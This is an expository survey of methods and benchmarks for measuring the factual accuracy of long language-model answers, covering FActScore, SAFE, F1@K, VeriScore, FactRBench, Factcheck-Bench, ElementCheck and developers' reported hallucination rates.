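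The entailment model that Huang trained for these measures was 99.1% accurate on test data made in the same way as its training data, compared with 89.5% to 94.3% for general entailment models. On SNLI, a large entailment dataset, it reached only 83.3%, while the best general model reached 94.9%. The first test was probably too easy, because Huang made the faulty splits by deleting whole claims or inserting claims from elsewhere in the text. The test therefore would not have included splits in which a claim had only lost its condition. Entropy also rises with the number of claims, which rewards the fine splitting that did the most harm in Hu and colleagues' tests.

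Huang proposes using the three measures as a reward to train small splitters, with 80 to 780 million parameters. Other researchers train the splitter on the verifier's results instead. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) leaves the large models unchanged and adds a policy of 4.73 million parameters that learns how finely to split for a particular verifier. The policy may need retraining for a different verifier. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also trains a splitter. In some of its remaining errors, the splitter left a statement with several parts whole, and the verifier accepted it on evidence for one part.

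Changing the model can also make old scores hard to reproduce. OpenAI has withdrawn the version of InstructGPT that split the original biographies. Chiang and Lee got almost the same results with a newer model, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) offers an open-source version of the whole procedure.

### What factual precision leaves out

A perfect splitter and a perfect verifier would still miss some errors. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both halves are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. Neither FActScore nor D-FActScore penalises the sentence if the splitter separates the halves. A splitter could keep the causal link as a separate claim, but the verifier would then need evidence about causes, which is harder to find than a date or a population.

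Another weakness is that FActScore counts every claim equally. If a biography contains 39 correct claims about schools, jobs and prizes and one false claim that its subject went to prison for fraud, its factual precision is 97.5%. It would score the same if the false claim were instead a wrong graduation year. Weighting claims by importance would distinguish these errors, but people would have to agree on the weights, which would depend on what the reader wanted to know.

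FActScore also doesn't penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision even though it describes her exclusion from the line of succession without explaining how she regained her place and became queen. A model can also raise its score by refusing difficult questions, especially when precision on obscure people is as low as 16%.

FActScore therefore recommends reporting the share of prompts answered and the average number of claims per answer alongside the score. These figures show when a model refuses often or writes very little, but not when it writes at length about the wrong things. Detecting that requires some idea of what a good answer should contain, or at least how many facts a reader would want.

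## SAFE and LongFact: open topics, web search and completeness

FActScore can check a biography using only its subject's Wikipedia page. But for most questions people ask a language model, no single page covers the answer, and precision alone doesn't distinguish a full answer from a very short one. In 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed both problems in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They introduced LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a program that checks the answers using Google Search. They also proposed F1@K, a score that drops when an answer contains too few facts.

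Wei and colleagues generated LongFact's 2,280 prompts with GPT-4, according to DailyAI. Some prompts ask about a particular person, place or other object, and others about a broad concept. The range is narrower than the number of topics suggests. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out in *VERISCORE* that Wei and colleagues used SAFE only on answers to the object questions. Six of the topics consist mostly of "Who is" questions, which call for the same kind of text as FActScore's biographies.

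### How SAFE checks an answer

Suppose someone asks a model who Edith Marlow was, and the answer includes the sentence "She designed the Tarnwick Bridge." SAFE uses a language model for each of these steps:

1. It splits the answer into atomic claims, with a prompt taken almost unchanged from FActScore.
2. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, so "she" becomes "Edith Marlow". FActScore can skip this step because it already knows which page to consult, but a search engine needs the name.
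3. It drops claims that have nothing to do with the question. In Wei and colleagues' example, a model asked about the Eiffel Tower adds that the Nile is in Egypt.
4. It sends queries about each remaining claim to Google.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

The relevance check in step 3 can remove relevant claims, and if a removed claim is false, the error is not counted in the score. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's first three steps on five texts, the check removed 11% of the 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. For instance, it removed the construction dates of a castle that an answer about finely decorated castles had given as an example.

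### SAFE against human annotators

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with existing human labels for about 16,000 facts. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that the two agreed on 72% of them. The researchers also examined 100 of the disagreements, which they picked at random according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*, and found SAFE right in 76. If that sample is representative, SAFE was right on at most

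72% + 0.76 × 28% ≈ 93%

of the facts, and the people on at most 79%. Both figures are upper limits because SAFE and the annotators may have made some of the same mistakes.

The paper called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, a researcher who often criticises inflated claims about AI, replied that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and likened it to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. ForkLog quotes a longer version of his post, in which he added that he found little about the human raters in a quick reading of the paper.

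The annotators' experience partly answers this objection. Song and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues tested SAFE only on FActScore's biographies, and Min and colleagues had recruited annotators with fact-checking experience to label those. These annotators rarely disagreed with one another, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of their 28% disagreement with SAFE.

But some of SAFE's advantage may come from having more sources, since the annotators compared each claim with Wikipedia while SAFE searched the web. If a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who followed the instructions would have marked it unsupported, and a reviewer with web access would have sided with SAFE. A fairer test would give experts the same search engine and enough time to use it.

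SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as the human annotators. If the comparison used the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, SAFE cost about 20 cents per biography. This low cost depends on using a cheap model, which DailyAI identifies as GPT-3.5-turbo. Song and colleagues estimate that with GPT-4, the fixed instructions for rewriting claims and checking relevance would alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, or roughly 60 cents for a biography with 35 claims.

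Wei and colleagues then used SAFE to score 13 models from four families, and larger models generally made fewer errors.

### F1@K: a score for precision and length

Let N be the number of claims in an answer, S the number that the evidence supports, and K the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. Then

P = S / N,

R = min(S / K, 1),

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

and the score is zero if S is zero. P is factual precision. R stands in for factual recall and stops rising once the answer contains K supported claims. With K = 64, a long answer with a few mistakes easily beats a short one with none:

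| Answer | P | R | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 supported claims, 10 unsupported | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.70 |
| 5 supported claims, none unsupported | 1.00 | 0.078 | 0.14 |

When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (N + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S / (N + K), which is half the current score. This threshold is 40/114, or about 35%, for the long answer above and 7% for the short one. A model trained to maximise F1@K would therefore learn to include guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right.

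OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* takes the opposite view, that errors are worse than abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the company's o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer about half the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A score that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher.

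The choice of K matters as much as the formula. The same two answers score as follows with other values:

| K | 40 supported, 10 unsupported | 5 supported, none unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The short answer scores higher if five facts are enough, but the formula doesn't determine how many are enough. For each type of prompt, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which was 32 for LongFact and 11 for ordinary requests to ChatGPT. This is less arbitrary than using one number for everything, but it makes the standard of completeness depend on how much the other models write. In their tests, a newer version of GPT-3.5 scored 43.5 and an older one 56.0, largely because the newer version wrote about half as many sentences.

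The same K also applies to easy and hard questions, although "When did Edith Marlow die?" needs one fact and a question about the causes of a war may need dozens. Because R only counts facts, 64 true statements about Marlow's furniture would earn full marks for completeness.

### VeriScore: leaving out what nobody can check

FActScore and SAFE try to check everything in a text. That suits biographies, but ordinary answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. One answer that Song and colleagues examined compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. If a program extracts the comparison as a claim, it will find no evidence for it and lower the answer's score.

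The VeriScore method extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, along with any details needed to identify it, such as the time and place. It gives the extracting model the neighbouring sentences so that the model can replace pronouns straight away, without SAFE's separate rewriting step. VeriScore found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of passages from non-fiction books and 0.03 in its stories.

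Three people compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The test somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which matches the instructions in VeriScore's prompt. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

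They then scored 16 models on six kinds of prompt, with 50 answers for each. The results for three of the models show how much the type of prompt matters:

| Model | LongFact | Biographies | Requests to ChatGPT | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 66.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 78.0 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B, version 0.2 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 51.5 |

GPT-4o had the highest average of the 16 models, but the small Mistral model came first on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. Its three-point lead may be due to chance, since there were only 50 answers per model, but GPT-4o clearly lacked the large advantage it had on biographies.

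An answer can get a low VeriScore without containing many errors. When people compared 320 claims with Google's results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted only 3% and didn't settle the other 42%. VeriScore puts contradicted and unsettled claims in one "unsupported" class, as FActScore does, so most of the claims that lower a model's score may be true.

### VeriFastScore: one step instead of sixty

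VeriScore is slow. For a typical 14-sentence answer, it calls one model 14 times to extract 23 claims, runs 23 searches and calls another model 23 times to judge the results. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces these model calls with a single one. It uses each sentence of the answer as a search query, then gives the answer and all the search results to a model of 8 billion parameters, which lists and labels the claims. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model on claims and labels that VeriScore produced.

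VeriFastScore reports running 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, although its average times per answer, 23 seconds against VeriScore's 104, imply a factor of about 4.5. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 when averaged for whole models. Individual verdicts were less consistent. VeriFastScore found the same claim and gave it the same label as VeriScore in 66% of cases, gave a different label in about 18% and missed the claim in 15%. Like FActScore's automatic version, it is therefore better at ranking models than at judging single claims. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore rather than with people, and a model trained on VeriScore's labels can learn its mistakes.

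As printed, Rajendhran and colleagues' version of F1@K has a flaw because its R is the total number of verifiable claims, whether or not the evidence supports them, divided by K. With K = 64, adding ten false claims to the five-claim answer above would raise its score from 0.14 to 0.28.

### VeriFact and FactRBench: recall against reference facts

To measure recall properly, a benchmark needs a list of facts a good answer should contain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such lists in *VERIFACT*, which introduces a checking method, VeriFact, and a benchmark, FactRBench.

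VeriFact adds a repair step to SAFE's splitting. It uses three language models to look for claims that have lost something essential, such as a condition, and causal or temporal links that the splitter missed. For instance, SAFE took an answer about gold and extracted the claim that the price could fall by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears. VeriFact restores such conditions before searching for evidence.

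VeriFact captured 87.1% of the facts that people had written out, and SAFE captured 77.5%, on answers chosen because SAFE often split them badly. The scoring might have favoured VeriFact, because GPT-4o did the scoring and was also one of VeriFact's three models. But a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o still captured 86.4%.

When people completed the faulty claims by hand, about a quarter of them received a different label, and many went from supported to contradicted. Precision scores based on SAFE's claims are therefore probably too high for this kind of text.

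FactRBench has 1,096 prompts, each with a list of reference facts. For 649 prompts that people had sent to language models, Liu and colleagues collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B and kept the facts that VeriFact found to be supported. For the other 447, which are questions posted on Reddit after January 2024, they used facts from highly rated human answers. The lists average about 64 to 71 facts, and recall is the share of a list's facts that a model's answer includes.

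| Model | Precision, all prompts | Recall, prompts to language models | Recall, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.8% | 62.8% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 80.3% | 61.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.5% | 68.4% | 13.8% |

GPT-4o and Qwen have almost the same precision, but GPT-4o's recall is 14 points higher on the first set of prompts. Part of this gap is an artefact, because GPT-4o helped to write the reference lists. Answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B went into those lists, and these four have the highest recall of the twelve models tested on that set. On the Reddit questions, where people supplied the facts, GPT-4o drops to fifth and Llama 3.1 405B to ninth. Liu and colleagues mark the affected scores as possibly inflated.

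The models' answers to Reddit questions had low recall, leaving out about five-sixths of the facts on the reference lists. But a good answer can omit many of those facts, because each list combines everything that several people chose to mention. The lists also treat every fact as equally important. Even so, they can reveal omissions that precision doesn't measure. When asked why English was not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B wrote that the country had no official language at the federal level, but didn't explain why. Its answer had 100% precision and 34% recall. F1@K would have penalised the answer for being short, while the reference list shows which reasons it left out.

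### What developers report

AI companies have adopted parts of these methods to measure their own models. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used prompts from LongFact and FActScore. An earlier model, o3, listed the relevant claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten by browsing the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

With browsing allowed, OpenAI reports error rates of about 1% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and about 5% for o3. The rates that OpenAI gives without browsing are higher, particularly for o3's biographies:

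| Model | Browsing | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| o3 | Yes | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | No | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | No | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |

Newer models did not do better in every comparison. Without browsing, the older GPT-4o had an error rate of 1.1% on LongFact's object questions, slightly below GPT-5's, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*.

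These rates are per claim, so they measure precision and not completeness. They also depend on which facts the model chooses to mention, which an open question leaves up to it. On SimpleQA, where each question asks for one particular fact, gpt-5-thinking without browsing answered 40% of the questions incorrectly.

The same system card describes a test on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower rate of wrong claims and 78% fewer answers with at least one major error. People agreed with the automatic grader on 75% of claims, close to SAFE's 72%. Like Wei and colleagues, OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than people did. Because disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large next to error rates of a few percent, the differences between models are probably more reliable than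 the exact rates.

An error rate per claim can also make answers look more reliable than they are. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were incorrect in a later test of this kind, but 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error.

By September 2026 OpenAI had changed its approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures how often the new model's answer contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. OpenAI reports substantially fewer errors than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with Astra. If those figures come from this test, they are shares of answers to unusually difficult prompts, and OpenAI warns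 against using such rates to estimate how often errors occur in normal use. They would not show that Astra makes more mistakes than GPT-5 did on LongFact.

Other reports rely on short questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists several such tests and gives the model's score on one of them, SimpleQA Verified, as 70.2% correct. Questions with a known answer avoid the problems of splitting a text into claims and searching for evidence, but they don't test whether a model stays accurate over several paragraphs.

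### When the search results are wrong

FEVER's annotators treated Wikipedia as reliable, and SAFE and its successors treat Google's search results in much the same way. The web contains far more facts than Wikipedia's introductions, but its pages vary far more in quality.

Search results often don't settle a claim. Song and colleagues read the full pages for 15 claims that Google's short excerpts had left undecided. This settled one claim. Two were too vague to check, and further searching on the other 12 found only weak evidence against one. One undecided claim in their tests was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. A specialist might know where to look, but a program that searches for the words of the claim probably won't find the answer.

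Search results can also conflict. VeriScore accepts a claim only if no result contradicts any part of it, so one inaccurate page can keep a true claim from being accepted. Results conflicted for only 7 of the 320 claims in the human study, but Rajendhran and colleagues list such conflicts among the recurring reasons why their own method and VeriScore labelled claims differently, since a slightly different query may return a different mix of pages.

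An error is harder to catch when the model and the search results share it. Language models learn from web pages, so a popular mistake can appear both in an answer and in the evidence used to check it. Browsing makes this more likely. If gpt-5-thinking copies a wrong date from a website and o3 finds the same website while grading, o3 may mark the date as true. Some of the improvement from browsing may therefore be closer agreement with the web rather than greater accuracy.

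Outdated pages cause similar problems. In March 2025 an executive order made English the official language of the United States, so the Llama answer that scored 100% for precision is now wrong, but pages written before the order still support the answer. FactRBench stores the web pages it uses as evidence so that researchers can repeat a test and get the same results. However, the stored pages also keep information that is no longer true.

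The problem becomes circular when search results include text written by language models. Suppose a model invents the claim that Edith Marlow built Tarnwick's library, and a travel website publishes it. A later search finds the website, and the verifier counts the claim as supported. If three more sites copy the first, the claim appears to have four sources. VeriScore's verifier receives the title, link and excerpt of up to ten results. These may be enough to recognise an unreliable site, but the verifier has no step for tracing where a statement came from.

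A checker could ignore pages published after the model's release, much as AVeriTeC's annotators tried to avoid pages published after a claim. This would exclude copies of that model's answers, but not text from earlier models. It would also exclude the evidence needed to check anything recent.

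## Factcheck-Bench: testing each stage of a fact checker

A checker such as SAFE may give an answer a low score because the answer contains errors, or because the checker split the answer badly, found the wrong pages or misread the right ones. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem while building Factcheck-Bench, their dataset for testing checkers. They wanted answers with many errors, so they scored ChatGPT's answers to a public set of questions with an automatic version of FActScore and kept those that scored below 20%. People then checked 55 of these answers claim by claim and found false or unverifiable claims in only 24.

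Comparing automatic scores with people's verdicts can show that a checker is wrong, but not why, so Factcheck-Bench records the correct result of each step, from splitting the text to rewriting it. Wang and colleagues first released the dataset in 2023 under the name Factcheck-GPT, which they now use for their checker, which follows the same steps.

### Ninety-four answers, labelled step by step

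The dataset contains 94 answers, mostly from ChatGPT. Their 311 sentences split into 678 atomic claims, of which 661 are check-worthy. Annotators found 472 of these true and 159 false, and could not settle the other 30. Each check-worthy claim comes with five passages from a web search, each labelled as fully supporting the claim, partly supporting it, refuting it or irrelevant to it.

The ten annotators ranged from master's students to professors, and all knew the field. They worked in pairs, each labelling an answer alone and then discussing the differences with their partner until they agreed. A third person joined in for the stance labels. They discarded cases they could not agree on. Wang and colleagues do not report a kappa or any other figure for how often partners differed at first, though they had found in an earlier trial that high agreement was hard to reach on splitting, evidence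 and stance.

The trial was also slow. A 120-word answer took about an hour and a half, and a 400-word answer took more than four hours. A tool that supplied automatic splits and search results cut this to 15 to 30 minutes for answers of 50 to 150 words.

The annotators also rated each claim's importance to the answer, which FActScore does not measure. They put 419 of the 678 claims in the top category and only 32 in the bottom one, so the ratings would do little to separate serious errors from trivial ones.

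### One answer through every stage

In the paper's worked example, a user asks who the king of Canada is. The model replies that Canada has no king because it is a constitutional monarchy. It then says that Canada is a republic, that its head of state in 2021 was Queen Elizabeth II, and that she was also queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. It adds that she has been head of state for 20 years, is arguably the country's most popular monarch and features in Canada's Walk of Fame.

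Splitting and decontextualising this answer gives nine claims. The one about popularity is an opinion, and the one about other prominent people isn't worth checking. The remaining seven go through the later stages:

| Claim | Stance of the five passages | Verdict | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada is a constitutional monarchy. | 4 support, 1 irrelevant | True | None |
| Constitutional monarchies do not have a king. | 3 refute, 2 irrelevant | False | Canada has King Charles III |
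| Canada is a republic. | 5 refute | False | Delete |
| The head of Canada in 2021 was Elizabeth II. | 1 supports, 2 partly support, 2 irrelevant | True | Name the current monarch |
| Elizabeth II was queen of 15 realms other than Canada. | 1 supports, 2 partly support, 2 irrelevant | True | None |
| Elizabeth II has been head of state for 20 years. | 1 partly supports, 2 refute, 2 irrelevant | False, after a further search | 70 years |
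| Elizabeth II features in Canada's Walk of Fame. | 5 irrelevant | Not enough evidence, treated as false | Delete |

Decontextualising "15 other realms" takes more than replacing a pronoun, because the annotator has to work out that "other" excludes Canada. Splitting also turned the answer's claim that Canada has no king into a claim about constitutional monarchies in general, the second in the table. This distortion does no harm here, since both claims are false.

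The final step can leave errors in the text even when the checker has judged every claim correctly. This step fails even in the published example, where Wang and colleagues' corrected answer names King Charles III and gives the right length of reign but still contains "the Republic of Canada" and the Walk of Fame, both of which the previous step had marked for deletion.

### Where the stages fail

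Wang and colleagues used these labels to test methods that were common in 2023 and 2024. The table compares their main results with the scores a program would get by always giving the same answer.

| Stage | Method | Result | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | ChatGPT | Same number of claims as people in 211 of 277 sentences | – |
| Check-worthy sentences | ChatGPT | 81% accuracy, 74% balanced accuracy | 89% accuracy, 50% balanced accuracy |
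| Retrieval | Google, five passages per claim | Enough to settle 439 of 661 claims | – |
| Stance, three labels | ChatGPT | 57% accuracy | 62% accuracy |
| Verdict | Factcheck-GPT, with GPT-4 | F1 of 0.63 on false claims | F1 of 0.33 |

Splitting text into claims looks like the easiest stage. Where ChatGPT and the annotators produced the same number of claims, their wording overlapped by 88%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement may arise because the annotators edited ChatGPT's splits. They labelled decontextualisation but did not score it separately.

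For check-worthiness, ChatGPT correctly set aside about 22 of the 34 sentences with nothing to check, but it also set aside 46 factual ones, a problem that its balanced accuracy obscures. About two-thirds of the sentences it discarded therefore needed checking, and a real checker would have missed any errors in them. Sending every sentence on to the next stage would have been safer for these answers. The dataset is of little use for testing how well a system chooses which individual claims to check, because only 17 of the 678 are opinions or not claims at all.

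Retrieval fails more often. Annotators judged 62% of the retrieved passages irrelevant. One passage, retrieved for a claim about which planets have land, came from a Reddit discussion of a video game. The search found enough evidence for about 74% of the true claims but only 52% of the false ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a search based on a false premise tends to return nothing useful, as FEVER's creators had also observed.

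Even when the search finds a refutation, the next stage may mislabel it. When ChatGPT labelled a passage as refuting a claim, it was right only 14% of the time, and it missed almost half the real refutations. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on entailment, did only slightly better. Only 161 of the 3,305 passages were refutations, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more false refutations than real ones.

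These results can't show the exact loss at each stage, because they have no common scale and Wang and colleagues did not run oracle tests like FEVER's, which replace one stage's output with a perfect answer. They do suggest that the worst losses occur in finding and recognising evidence against false claims.

The final verdicts fit this pattern. Factcheck-GPT caught 80% of the false claims, but only 52% of the claims it called false actually were, so a user would have to investigate almost as many false alarms as real errors. These figures overstate how well a complete checker would do, because people had already split, rewritten and selected the claims in the test.

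### Correcting the text

To test correction, Wang and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the 61 faulty answers with lists of true claims and asked them to fix the errors while keeping the style. Human raters preferred a version by GPT-4 in 43 cases and one by ChatGPT in 23.

Correcting an answer can introduce a new error, even when every claim on the list of corrections is true. For a question about the oldest justice on the US Supreme Court in 1980, the original answer named William O. Douglas, born in 1898, who had served from 1939 to 1975. William J. Brennan Jr. was the right answer. ChatGPT replaced the name in the first sentence but left the next one beginning with "He", so its version gave Brennan the birth date and career of Douglas. GPT-4 avoided this by naming Douglas again, and the human editor deleted everything after the first sentence.

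Automatic measures were nearly useless for judging these corrections. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, scored the models' versions between 0.953 and 0.956 for similarity to the human corrections. The faulty originals scored 0.955, so a program that changed nothing would have done about as well as the models. A wrong name or date has little effect on a text's overall meaning, even if it is the only thing the user asked about.

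*InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, gives corrections more structure by labelling each error by type and attaching the evidence, a justification and a corrected version. It checks answers against supplied documents, so it does not test the search step that failed so often in Factcheck-Bench.

### Comparing whole checkers

A single dataset of 94 answers can't show whether one checker is generally better than another. *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as Factcheck-Bench, therefore tested several checkers on that dataset and two others. FacTool-QA has 233 claims from answers to 50 questions. The world-knowledge part of FELM (Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 532 segments, each roughly a sentence, from answers to 184 questions. FELM labels each segment as true or false but doesn't include corrections.

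All the checkers received the same ready-made claims or segments. The table gives their F1 scores on the false ones:

| Checker | Evidence | Factcheck-Bench | FacTool-QA | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | None | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| FActScore, with GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| FacTool, with GPT-3.5 | Web | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Perplexity.ai | Web | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
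| Factcheck-GPT, with GPT-4 | Web | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Factcheck-GPT did best on all three datasets. On FELM, it was the only checker in the table to beat a baseline that labels everything false. FELM's longer units may partly explain this, since a segment can mix true and false information. Chen and colleagues had found that checkers tended to detect errors better when they worked with claims rather than sentences.

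Factcheck-GPT used a stronger language model than FacTool, a different search service and different prompts, and any of these could explain its higher ranking. It also took almost eight hours and cost $40 to check the 765 items in FacTool-QA and FELM, while FacTool took half an hour and cost about $15.

Another result casts doubt on how far such scores carry over to normal use. *OpenFactCheck* used FacTool to check new answers from GPT-4 and two versions of LLaMA 2, and reports that 89% to 94% of their claims were true. On the human-labelled datasets, the same checker had accepted only 59% to 74% of the true claims. At those rates, it would have accepted at most 74% of the claims in the new answers, even if all of them were true. FacTool extracted the claims from the new answers itself, and it may have produced simpler ones that were easier to confirm. The benchmark had skipped that stage,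 so its scores could not show this difference.

### Checking sentences whole

The work on FActScore found that splitting text into claims can remove conditions and change meanings, so some researchers have returned to checking sentences. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a sentence-level dataset, FastFact-Sent, from FastFact-Bench, which has 6,953 human-labelled claims from long answers but doesn't record which sentence each claim came from. They used a similarity search to propose a source sentence for each claim and GPT-5.1 to confirm that the sentence entails the claim. FastFact-Sent has 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 answers averaging 465 words. Two people reviewed 500 of the matches and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97.4% and 95.2% of them.

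Their checker, also called ElementCheck, decides how closely to examine each sentence:

1. It selects the check-worthy sentences and replaces pronouns with names.
2. It lists the people, places, dates and other things in a sentence, and links each pair that the sentence connects by a checkable fact.
3. If all the items are connected and no two are more than three links apart, it checks the sentence whole.
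4. Otherwise, it checks each link separately, with the full sentence as context. One refuted link makes the sentence refuted, and the sentence is supported only if every link is.
5. If some links remain undecided and none is refuted, it rewrites those parts as claims and searches again.

The sentence "Edith Marlow designed the Tarnwick Bridge, which opened in 1931" has two links, from Marlow to the bridge and from the bridge to the year, so ElementCheck would check it whole. The sentence "Marlow, who trained in Leeds, designed the bridge that leads to Carrow, where a ferry once docked" would get the closer check because it has a chain of four links, from Leeds to Marlow, then to the bridge, to Carrow and to the ferry.

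To compare methods fairly, the researchers used 2,468 sentences that had a verdict from each of three checkers, with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. The table shows balanced accuracy. Guessing would score 50% with two labels and 33% with three.

| Checker | Supported or not | Supported, refuted or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| FastFact | 65.1% | 48.0% |
| ElementCheck | 73.8% | 57.1% |

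ElementCheck was no better than VeriScore at separating supported sentences from the rest, but it was better at telling refuted sentences from undecided ones. That distinction matters because a reader would want to correct a refuted sentence but might only look for a source for an undecided one.

Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that the second search matters most. When ElementCheck examined every sentence link by link, adding the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences it caught from 16% to 52%. Doubling the search results from ten to twenty without a second search made it catch fewer, apparently because extra results from a vague first search don't supply what a precise question finds.

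The evidence for choosing sentences by complexity is weaker. This step cut the share of sentences that needed a second search from 59% to 21% without lowering balanced accuracy, so it saves work. But in a separate test, the researchers sent 37% of sentences to the link-by-link check, without the second search, and varied only how they chose them. Choosing by the graph of links gave a balanced accuracy of 66.1%, compared with between 65.1% and 65.7% when choosing by sentence length, by number of items or at random. Most of the saving could therefore come from checking fewer sentences closely, whichever ones they are.

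### The same stages for public claims

Research on checking public claims has long tested the stages separately. For example, CheckThat! is a series of competitions at CLEF, a European conference for evaluating search and language systems. Its early editions concentrated on check-worthiness, evidence retrieval and verification, and later ones added related tasks (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*).

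Deciding which claims are check-worthy is harder for a newsroom covering a two-hour debate than it is in Factcheck-Bench, where calling every claim check-worthy is nearly right. A newsroom that did the same would have far too much to check, and informed people can reasonably disagree about which statements matter.

The 2026 edition returned its focus to the main stages with three tasks. In the first, systems find the scientific source behind a claim on the web. Journalists do similar work when they trace a rumour to its origin, but FEVER never required it. In the second, systems check claims about numbers and times, with a reasoning component added this year. In the third, systems go beyond the verdict and write a full fact-checking article.

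Such an article is closer than a label to what a fact-checking organisation publishes, but it is much harder to score. It is a long text with many claims, so it could reach the right verdict and still misquote a source or leave out the deciding fact. Judging it properly requires fact-checking the article too, which involves the same stages and can introduce errors at each one.

### Stage scores and final scores

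Stage labels are most useful to someone repairing a checker. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a true claim. If all five passages it retrieved were irrelevant, the developer should improve the search. If three of them supported the claim, the fault lies in how the model interpreted them. A final score counts both cases as the same error, and *OpenFactCheck*'s comparison doesn't show which stage failed for any of the checkers it ranks.

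But the scores for individual stages don't predict what a user will get. Wang and colleagues' search found enough evidence for only 52% of the false claims, yet Factcheck-GPT caught 80% of them. Factcheck-GPT ran its own searches, and GPT-4 may have labelled some claims false based on its training data or because it lacked evidence for them. Treating a lack of evidence as a sign of falsehood would also help explain the system's many false alarms. A later stage can thus make up for a weak one, but it can also introduce errors, as when the correction of the answer about Douglas turned true claims into a false sentence.

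Labels for each stage also suit only checkers that work in those stages. *A Systematic Survey of Claim Verification* (Zerong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 198 studies and identified limitations in the conventional sequence of steps and pitfalls in splitting claims. A model that reads a whole answer, browses the web and marks the faulty words may never produce a list of atomic claims. A benchmark could not score such a model on splitting, and it would be wrong to count this as a failure.

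*ElementCheck* shows the reverse problem. To compare checkers that split text with one that mostly doesn't, the researchers matched each extracted claim to the most similar sentence and counted a sentence as missed if no match was close enough. They then multiplied balanced accuracy by the share of sentences covered. With GPT-4o mini, averaged over three datasets, ElementCheck scored 52.4% on this combined measure and VeriScore 47.4%. Their balanced accuracies were almost equal, at 64.8% and 64.5%, so nearly all of the lead came from coverage. VeriScore probably did omit some of the missing sentences, but others may have been covered by claims reworded too heavily for the program to match.

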